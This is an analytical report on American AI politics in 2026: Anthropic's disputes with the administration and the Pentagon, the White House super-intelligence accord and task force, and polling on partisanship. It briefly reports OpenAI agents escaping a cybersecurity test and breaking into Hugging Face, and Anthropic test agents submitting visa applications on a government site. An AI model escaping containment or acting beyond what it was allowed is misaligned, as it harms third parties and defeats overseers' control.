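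Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later. He pointed out that the company had praised much of Trump's AI plan, held a defence contract worth up to $200 million and refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. He wrote that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard but had supported California's SB 53 because Congress was not acting. That law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups were also among Anthropic's most important customers, so he saw no reason for the company to harm them.

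Sacks was wrong about where the state laws came from. SB 1047 came from Scott Wiener and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, and Anthropic's main effect on the bill was to weaken it. His suspicion of the company's motives is harder to dismiss, since Anthropic, like OpenAI, already does most of what such laws require.

### The Defense Department and Claude

The second dispute was about what the armed forces could do with Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without a human involved. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to buy AI only on terms that allowed "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to drop the two restrictions. If Amodei refused, the department could cancel the contract, label the company a risk to the military supply chain, or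 force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, the 1950 law that Biden had used to make developers report their safety tests.

Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, a measure designed for suppliers that might let a foreign enemy into American systems. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department that night. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington allowed a second version of the label, based on a different law, to stand while it considered the case.

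The department said that it had no interest in either use. It argued that a supplier should not have a veto over lawful military operations, especially in a crisis, because in a democracy the law and elected officials set the limits. Anthropic answered that the law was out of date. Officials can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing, and AI makes it easy to combine those records into a file on almost everyone. The company also argued that no current model was reliable enough to fire a weapon on its own.

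This dispute differed from the one over safety regulation because Anthropic wanted to restrict the government, whereas in the fight over state laws it wanted the government to restrict companies. Someone could side with Hegseth and still want compulsory audits of frontier developers. His argument that public officials, not a private company, should decide such questions is a fairly good argument for regulating those developers by law. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause training on the same day as Hegseth's ultimatum, but this did not settle the dispute, because he had never objected to the pledge.

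In politics, though, the two quarrels soon merged. In September, Trump attacked Amodei over AI safety, writing that his administration had already stopped Amodei from doing bad things and that Amodei was "now pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'" (The Western Journal, *Trump Goes Nuclear on Truth Social*, 2026).

### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, after escaping from a cybersecurity test. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

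Politicians could discuss the attack without believing in superintelligence, because one company had lost control of its software and another had suffered for it. On 4 August the White House called in OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were annoyed because the government did not publish its rulebook. The administration was already negotiating with the industry about safety several weeks before the president called the danger a hoax.

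Employees of the frontier companies then went further with an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which called on the government to help build a way of slowing AI development if that became necessary. Nearly 1,400 employees supported it by mid-September, according to The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?*. The letter was more cautious than the 2023 call for a six-month pause, because it asked for the means to slow down without saying when to use them. But while the 2023 letter was an appeal to the companies, mostly from outsiders, this one came from people building the models, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

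In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, publicly resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could "kill us all" before the end of the decade and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", a phrase quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*. He repeated the warning on prime-time television. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed there, called him "correct" and put the chance of such a catastrophe above 10%.

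Giving up a lucrative job is better evidence of sincerity than signing a letter, but it is weak evidence that the forecast is right. Hubinger's figure is about twice the median answer in surveys of AI researchers, and it is no more measurable than theirs. The exchange mattered politically because a senior scientist had publicly confirmed that the young man was not alone in his alarm.

Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. His main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this had begun across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that, unchecked, it "could outrun our ability to understand and control these systems". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate internationally.

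Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators, which fits the reason it gave in February for dropping its pledge to pause, that one company could not usefully stop alone. Competitors who agree to hold back a product may also be breaking antitrust law. Hindustan Times noted that the companies would probably need an exemption from Congress, and Senator Ted Cruz opposed one at a hearing that week. His advice was "If you're about to destroy the world, how about, don't", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning*.

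Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Amodei. Altman also postponed OpenAI's share sale until 2027, according to The National Memo's *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*. Sceptics had long suspected that talk of catastrophe was meant to make the product look powerful to investors. A company hoping to profit from such talk would be unlikely to delay the sale, but OpenAI also had good commercial reasons not to offer shares straight after its agents had attacked another firm.

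### The Pro-Human Assembly

On 15 September the independent senator Bernie Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. They agreed that technology "oligarchs" had too much power and that Congress should quickly pass a law to slow AI down. Sanders wanted a pause. Bannon told Americans not to trust anything the heads of AI companies said, and complained that anyone who questioned acceleration was accused of supporting China.

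Neither man was siding with Amodei. Many people at the assembly saw the companies as the source of the danger, and a plan for those companies to agree among themselves how fast to go would hardly have reassured them. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* quotes a similar point from Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group. She thought the public should believe the executives when they say the technology is dangerous, but should not let them write the policy.

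### "HOAX"

Trump had already answered on 13 September, in Ireland, when he called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. The next day he published a series of posts on his platform, Truth Social. In the longest, he wrote that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX", and likened it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. RedState's *Trump* (2026) reproduces that post and two others. In one of them he wrote that the people warning about AI were the same people who had said climate change would extinguish the world, and were now "on to the next one". He also called them "Revolutionaries for a Bad and Evil Cause" and said the public would soon learn that they worked for people who did not have America's interests at heart.

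Another Trump post, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, blamed "the Radical Left Dumocrats" and compared the "AI Hoax" to "their Global Warming Scam". He repeated the comparison about a week later, Truthout reported in *Trump Compares AI Warnings to Past Climate Fears*. In The American Conservative's view, the White House was also trying out effective altruism as an enemy within that it could blame for any doubts about unrestricted development.

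The posts contain an argument as well as abuse. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but a year earlier Sacks had said that Anthropic wanted regulation because it would profit from it. If the rules would bankrupt the companies asking for them, their request is evidence that they mean what they say. The two claims conflict unless the executives expect milder rules than the ones they ask for.

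He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had great "CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. The second claim has some basis, since his officials had restricted access to two Anthropic models that summer. But the main federal hacking law punishes intentional break-ins, so it fits poorly when a company's software breaks into a computer without anyone at the company intending it. Relying on a president's judgement also means that the safeguard can change with each new president.

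Some of Trump's supporting claims were doubtful. He wrote that President Xi Jinping had "just announced" that China would do nothing to hinder AI, and that Google wanted to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, found that Trump gave no source for Xi's statement and cited nothing from Google about permits, though Google had announced a €13 billion investment in Finnish data centres.

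Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, was more careful, telling reporters that by "hoax" the president meant that people would not all be dead in ten years. He said that everyone had seen "this movie" before, in which the media and social media get "spun up" and people hear such predictions. As an example of the harm such alarms can do, the Fox News host Will Cain said that fear had set nuclear power back by half a century.

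This is a reasonable argument for demanding evidence before acting on a forecast of doom. Nuclear power is a good example, but climate change is not, because the central prediction that greenhouse gases would warm the planet came true. Even Hubinger's estimate is compatible with a nearly 90% chance that humanity survives, so someone could agree with Johnson that people will probably be alive in ten years and still think the risk far too high. The attack on Hugging Face had also already happened, so concern about it did not depend on a forecast.

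### "Building Frankenstein"

Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in 2025 to be suspicious of large firms that ask for safety rules, and he now called the executives' appeals a "Trojan horse". On 15 September he added that firms "building Frankenstein" should stop without waiting for anyone else. Johnson said the laboratories should "self-police", and warned that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China".

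Vance's challenge is hard for the executives to answer, since most people who thought their product might kill everyone would stop making it. Amodei gives the same answer that justified founding Anthropic, that someone less careful would build it anyway. Every company can say that about the others, which is a reason for a law that binds them all. Vance's position doesn't solve this problem, because the companies that take the danger most seriously would leave the market while the rest remained unrestricted.

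### The administration's case about China

The administration's case about China deserves more attention than its talk of hoaxes. In October Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, framed it as a matter of defence. He told CNBC that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea all have real technical ability, and that AI "amplifies" the existing threat to power, water and military networks (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).

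On this argument, a model that can find weaknesses in software helps both attackers and defenders, and whoever has the better model finds the weaknesses first. If American companies lead, they can repair American systems before anyone uses a foreign model to attack them. If they slow down and their rivals do not, foreign governments will for a time be able to find holes that Americans cannot. Nobody could easily check whether China was keeping to an agreement to slow down, and the country that lost the race might not get another chance. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," Trump said in remarks quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, adding that there would probably be no second place.

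How strong an objection this is to regulation depends on what the regulation does. Suppose American developers are nine months ahead. If each new model must wait two months for safety tests while its developer trains the next one, the lead in released models falls to seven months and stays there. If a law instead slowed American progress by a quarter, China would gain three months every year and catch up in three years. Only the second law would eventually end the American lead, which is presumably why Amodei included international cooperation in his plan. That would take longer if the United States is leading "by a lot", as Trump had written on 14 September.

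Two cases that Frudd describes alongside Clayton's warning support some safety rules. In October the authorities arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, alleging that he had hidden a recording device in an office used for confidential meetings. Anthropic had reported a month earlier that the Iranian government used the company's models to track American warships. Stronger security at the laboratories would help prevent spying. In the Iranian case the danger came from an American model, and a better model would increase that danger unless the developer could also detect and stop such use.

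### The accord of 29 September

Fifteen days after the "hoax" posts, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and Palantir attended but did not sign, and neither did Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The same day, Trump ordered the government to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

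The one-page accord calls for four layers of control from each company. Officials and the signatories agreed on dates for these layers at a meeting on 3 December, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates.

| Layer | What the company does | Date agreed in December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal controls | Monitors its models' abilities and alignment in training and in use, and keeps them from entering systems they should not | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
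| Internal team | Checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses whether the safeguards work | Hire by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversees the controls and receives the auditors' reports | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The controls cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The clause about entering other systems evidently responds to the summer's break-ins.

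The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", which means that no court will enforce it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. A breach might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sometimes treat a company's broken public promise as deception of customers, but nobody has said that the FTC would use the accord this way.

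The accord is stronger than the state laws in one respect, its call for an outside auditor. Lobbying had removed that provision from the Californian and New York laws, and the accord calls for it a year before Illinois does. But none of the accord's four layers obliges a company to publish its safety plan or report an incident to the government, which all three states require. The accord also does not address the pace of development, the subject of Amodei's essay.

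### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Clayton in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the force would consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks of AI and the consequences of regulating it too much.

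The membership of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" suggests little enthusiasm for strict rules. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vance and Hegseth as members and Sacks as an outside participant. The three vice-chairs are Emil Michael, who led the Defense Department's negotiations with Anthropic; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC.

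At its first meeting, on 15 October, the force adopted a charter and asked the president's scientific advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). Two days later, Clayton's tone was very different from that of the September posts. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that Americans want the government to be the "cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. He was considering making incident reports compulsory, partly because agents Anthropic was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August.

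However, there was no federal law on frontier models for Clayton to enforce. Without one, he could tell a company to repair the damage, as he said he had told Anthropic, but the company could decide how far to cooperate. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, objected that the force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Josh Gottheimer, another House Democrat, asked whether it would produce real protections or just publicity.

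The Justice Department announced its own task force in the week of the midterm elections. According to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, its job is to protect American AI from foreign agents and fraudsters. It treats AI companies as possible victims and has little to do with harm that their models cause.

### Concession or deflection

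The administration did give ground. In the middle of September the president was saying that he was the only guardrail AI needed. By the end of the month he had signed a text that treats model alignment as something companies must monitor and outsiders must check. The text also says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Clayton's interest in compulsory reporting goes further than anything the White House had accepted by February, when it called Utah's mild bill "unfixable".

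The White House conceded to the safety movement on the point that burdened the industry least. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Meta and Musk's company had promised less, so the accord adds more to their commitments, but each can choose its own auditor and does not have to publish the auditor's findings.

The accord also gave Congress a reason to wait. Hindustan Times described several stronger proposals under discussion in September. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It was thought to let the government ask a court to block a model's release. A bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit their models to the government for testing. Johnson, who wanted companies to police themselves, attended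 the meeting that produced the accord. The meeting took place five weeks before the elections, and the force's report was not due until three months after them.

The White House conceded that companies should have controls and outside checks, but deflected the demands for a binding law and a slower pace. The meeting in August suggests that officials already wanted something close to a voluntary arrangement, and that the September alarm made them announce it sooner and with more ceremony. Clayton's recommendation on incident reports will be a better sign of how far they have moved, because a duty to report would be the first part of the arrangement that companies could not choose to drop.

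## Is the debate becoming party-political?

The parties' leaders are further apart on AI than their voters, although each party is also divided internally. AI looked a lot like a party issue by the end of 2026, because the Republican president had called fears about it a hoax and the Democrats had won both houses of Congress after many of them campaigned against technology companies. Polls from 2025 and 2026 show a moderate gap between Democratic and Republican voters on regulation, a smaller one on how dangerous AI is, and no settled view of which party would handle it better.

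### What voters want

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides some of the best evidence because the Center questioned mostly the same people in spring and summer 2026. Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, asked about strict regulation a year earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports a September survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. In October, Reuters/Ipsos polled the country and The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) polled Georgia. Pew Research Center (2026) asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* (2026) covers a survey by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

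| Poll | Sample | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eichen and colleagues, April 2025 | US adults | Government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 US adults | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Pew Research Center, June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | 34% | 54% |
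| AP-NORC, September 2026 | US adults | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October 2026 | National | In favour of stricter regulation | 80% | 61% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, October 2026 | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia | Government should do more to regulate AI, rather than companies regulating themselves | 82% | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | Voters | Safety tests before release should be mandatory | 72% | 72% |

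In 2026 the gap between Republicans and Democrats was about 20 points when pollsters asked about the pace of AI or about regulation in general, but it almost disappeared when the AI Policy Institute described a particular safeguard. Part of the reason for the gap is that Republicans ran the federal government, so a Republican who said the government had done too little was criticising a Republican administration. In Annenberg's summer survey, 31% of Republicans thought the government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Only 9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats thought it had done too much.

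Most Trump voters reject the idea that the government should leave AI alone. In Politico's *Poll* (2026), only 13% wanted it to stay out and let the market decide, while about three in four wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies. Broad principles are close to what much of the opposition says it wants, so this result doesn't show that these voters would support audits or penalties.

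The AI Policy Institute's results also need some caution, because its questions name a benefit without mentioning possible drawbacks. For example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch, but few people would object to one described that way.

The parties are probably most divided over the risk of losing ground to China. In 2024, TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported that 75% of voters in each party preferred a careful approach over moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, which made it hard to reject. By September 2026, 63% of people in a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind (Goddard, 2026,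 *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Many people apparently believe that AI might kill everyone and still don't want America to risk coming second. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

### Whether the gap has grown

Different questions produce different gaps, so the best test is one that a pollster has repeated. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Republicans used to worry more. In 2021 they were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, found that the gap had closed by June 2025:

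| | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Republicans more concerned than excited | 59% | 50% |
| Democrats more concerned than excited | 46% | 51% |

The gap therefore shrank from 13 points to one in 2025. But the parties were moving in opposite directions, so they may only have been passing each other.

National concern was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, which hid the change between the parties. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) analyses the latest survey by age. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64. Younger Americans lean Democratic, so some of the change between the parties may be a change between generations.

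A second repeated question shows a similar pattern. In December 2025, a Fox News poll found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier. Worry rose ten points among Democrats and eleven among independents, which implies a much smaller rise among Republicans.

Over a shorter period, Annenberg found no growth in the gap between the parties. Between its spring and summer surveys, the share who thought the government had done too little rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans. The gap narrowed from 24 points to 22, a change too small to distinguish from sampling error. The second survey ended in July, two months before Trump's "hoax" posts, so it cannot show whether they had any effect.

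Trust has changed much more than worry. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) compares the shares of each party with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and in American companies to develop and use it responsibly:

| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Republicans, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2026 |
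| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US government | 54% | 70% | 74% | 61% |
| US companies | 59% | 60% | 65% | 53% |

The reversal on the government happened because the White House changed hands in between, and it would probably reverse again under a Democratic president. The change on companies is harder to explain because the leading companies were mostly the same in both years. Axios (2026) found a similar change in its annual survey of corporate reputations, where OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and twelve points higher in 2026. People seem to have changed their opinion of the industry after it became associated with Trump.

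### Which party voters trust

Political scientists say a party "owns" an issue when voters consistently think it would handle the issue better than its rival. Democrats usually own healthcare, but neither party owns AI. Polls that seem to conflict on this mostly gave respondents different answer options.

An NBC News poll from early March, reported in *Poll* (Smith, 2026), and the AP-NORC poll both let voters say that neither party was doing a good job. An April poll by Fox News (2026) made almost everyone choose between the parties. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports the results of a New York Times/Siena poll published on 15 September.

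| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Neither, both equally or no choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NBC News, March | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| Fox News, April | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| New York Times/Siena, September | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| AP-NORC, September | About 20% | About 20% | Nearly 60% |

The leads in the Fox and Siena polls are both within the margin of error. About a third to two-fifths of people choose "neither" when they can, and many of them appear to support one party when they have to pick. Only about half of people who identify with a party told AP-NORC that their own side was better equipped to deal with AI.

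A week after the Siena poll, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave the Democrats a "significant advantage", which was a little surprising because the pollster's results often favour Republicans. Rasmussen interviewed 1,074 likely voters, who were probably more Democratic than the wider electorate in 2026. The interviews ran from 16 to 20 September, just after the "hoax" posts, whereas Siena must have done most of its interviews before them. The posts may have hurt Trump's party, but the two polls used different methods, so comparing them cannot show that they did.

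The Siena result was good for Republicans mainly compared with their results on other issues, since AI was the only one in the poll on which they led. Even on AI, they led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30.

### Where the politicians stand

Trump clearly opposes slowing AI down, but the Democratic leaders have been much vaguer. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the party's leader in the House, avoided taking a position on a plan to block state AI laws, saying the matter had not yet reached the leadership. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reported a poll by the progressive group Demand Progress in which 56% of Democratic voters wanted him and Chuck Schumer, the party's leader in the Senate, to fight the plan.

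Democrats did not immediately settle their position on AI after winning the midterms. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January 2027, had declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs lobbied against it to protect their own powers. Chris Van Hollen, who challenged Schumer for the Senate leadership, had backed a joint committee of both houses. Schumer won on 1 December without saying whether he supported the joint committee.

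Congress has voted on AI too rarely for its votes to show much about party divisions. Republicans were more divided than the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 suggests. Sponsorship better shows who is willing to cooperate, and the most serious bills on frontier models had sponsors from both parties. But a few Republicans can sponsor a bill that most of their party would vote against.

In November, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas. More than two dozen members have joined, about 6% of the House. They plan to help write bills. When an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, they also plan to use their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out quickly what went wrong.

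A congressional caucus is an informal group with no power to pass or block legislation, so a Republican risks very little by joining. Its members could still be useful when a bill needs votes from both parties. A vote on binding rules that Trump opposed would be a harder test of Republican support, but Congress has not yet held one.

The states may divide along party lines first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November and now hold 30 governorships. They can pass AI laws without Republican votes in states they fully control, and those laws will look Democratic even where Republican voters like them.

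### The camps inside each party

People who agree that AI companies have too much freedom often want quite different things done about it.

| Camp | Examples | Main aims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technology investors (right) | Marc Andreessen, David Sacks | Fast development, federal preemption |
| Populists and religious conservatives (right) | Josh Hawley, Ron DeSantis, Steve Bannon | Protection of jobs, children and communities from large technology firms |
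| Pro-business middle (right) | Ted Cruz, most elected Republicans | Light rules, with occasional concessions |
| Safety advocates (mostly left, with Republican allies) | Scott Wiener, Alex Bores | Binding duties on frontier developers |
| Labour and economic populists (left) | Bernie Sanders, teachers' unions | Protection of jobs, less power for AI companies and their owners |
| Data-centre opponents (left, with many Republican voters) | Environmental groups, Gina Hinojosa | Moratoriums, lower bills, less use of water and power |

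The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes the three Republican camps. The investors are the smallest camp, but they have money and access to the White House. Many of the sceptics draw on Christian social thought, including a papal encyclical on the dangers of AI. They also remember how industrial workers lost their jobs to globalisation, and fear that many more people will lose theirs to AI. Their proposals for protecting workers are often vague, because Republicans are uncomfortable with telling companies whom to employ.

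The middle camp matters most for legislation, since it includes nearly all Republicans in Congress. It has no strong convictions about AI and usually sides with the investors, but will make minor concessions when voters are angry. For example, many of its members want data centre owners to pay extra for power but will not support a ban. This is bad for safety advocates today, but it also means that most Republican legislators are not deeply committed to the opposition.

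Republicans disagree among themselves about selling advanced chips to China and about whether the government should own shares in AI companies. The labels given to groups in the debate are also not always reliable. Brad Littlejohn, who compares AI to a runaway train, advises Alliance for a Better Future, which The American Conservative describes as socially conservative. But Gage lists a group of the same name as a pro-AI ally of Leading the Future.

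On the left, the main disagreement is about strategy. Guardrails Alliance and similar groups want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. If they succeed, Public First will find it harder to persuade Republicans to take up AI safety.

The left's aims also conflict. A union might accept a very powerful model if its members kept their jobs, and an environmental group might accept a data centre that ran on clean power. Neither outcome would reassure someone worried about losing control of the model.

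### What the data-centre votes were about

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, more than half of them in Ohio. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that the industry lost every vote except the one in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures included bans, moratoriums, limits on energy use, advisory votes and, in Kansas, a prohibition on a type of battery storage.

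Places usually hold such votes because somebody has proposed a building and the neighbours have organised against it, so 40 out of 41 is not a fair sample of national opinion. But national surveys also find strong opposition. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) presents an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 76% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their own communities. The researchers asked people to explain in their own words:

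| Reason | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Environmental harm | 28% |
| Quality of life | 15% |
| Broad distrust of AI and the industry | 13% |
| Higher utility costs | 10% |

Only the 13% who distrusted AI or its makers gave a reason that could have much to do with safety, and some of them were probably thinking of jobs or privacy. Most of the others gave reasons that could also apply to a warehouse or a factory.

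Annenberg's two surveys show more clearly that opposition to data centres grew without a noticeable rise in worry about AI itself. Opposition to new local data centres rose from 49% to 61% in about four months. Over the same period, the share of people who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by only 2.5 points, which could be chance, and the share who expected AI to harm the country did not rise.

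Still, the two attitudes are related. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed local data centres, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Data centres are also the only part of the AI industry that most people can vote against. Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said in Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that the centres stand for "a fear and an angst" about losing jobs to AI and paying more for energy.

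The NBC exit poll found that 23% of voters considered AI and data centres crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33% considered them a major factor. These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because the question combined two subjects and people asked about one issue at a time tend to call each important. When a Marquette poll in Wisconsin let voters compare concerns, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. CBS also reported that more than half of voters considered data centres a major factor, but American networks usually share an exit poll, so this may not be separate evidence.

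The Conversation's survey found that people who opposed data centres were more likely to support Democratic candidates for Congress, after allowing for party, ideology and demographic differences. A single survey can't show whether the issue lost Republicans votes or whether people who had already decided to vote Democratic picked up the Democrats' objections to data centres.

Republican politicians acted as if they were losing votes. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. He still lost to Hinojosa, who said the pause was "in name only".

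These votes probably have little direct effect on AI safety. A town that bans a data centre doesn't require anyone to test a model, and the developer can build elsewhere. If enough places did the same, a shortage of computing power might slow frontier training, but nobody would have designed the delay to make the models safer.

### The comparison with climate change

Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, the standard example of a scientific question that became partisan. In 1997 Gallup found that slightly under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about four in ten Republicans. The scientific evidence grew stronger over that period, so it cannot explain why Republicans became less convinced.

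The usual explanation is that hardly anyone has time to study such questions. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that people absorb arguments from politicians and commentators, and accept or reject them partly according to which side they come from. The opinions of people who follow politics closely tend to shift in the same direction while leaders agree, but these people are the first to divide when leaders disagree, because they have heard the most from their own side.

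In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed how strong this effect can be. He gave students a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told them which party supported it. Liberal students favoured even the strict proposal if told Democrats supported it, and conservative students favoured even the generous one if told Republicans did. The students believed they were judging the proposal on its merits.

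People also react against the other party. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula studied decades of American news about climate change and found that Republican scepticism seemed to follow statements by Democratic politicians more closely than those by Republican politicians. If so, a cause can lose support among Republican voters when prominent Democrats adopt it, even if Republican leaders say little.

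The president now tells his supporters that the danger from AI is a hoax, which is one of the conditions for this kind of split. They also hear the opposite from Hawley, Bannon and some religious leaders, but that disagreement may not last. Republicans were once divided on climate too. John McCain proposed limits on greenhouse gas emissions in 2003 and still became the party's presidential candidate in 2008, but Republicans who shared his view later became rare in Congress.

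So far, party identity seems to have had little effect on beliefs about the danger itself. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a July 2023 survey in which three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. In April 2025, Eichen and colleagues found that 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, a gap of only seven points, believed AI would threaten humanity's future. The question was worded differently in the two surveys, so the lower figures do not show a decline.

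Eichen and colleagues also found that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation after adjusting for ideology, age, race, education and other characteristics. This is weaker evidence than it seems that party doesn't matter. Most conservatives are Republicans and most liberals are Democrats, so adjusting for ideology also removes much of the effect of party.

Data centres are the clearest case in which Republican voters did not follow Trump. He promoted them throughout 2026 and said that people who didn't want one must want to live in "squalor". Yet in Annenberg's surveys, opposition rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans, slightly more than it did among Democrats. Some Republican politicians then changed their position to match their voters'.

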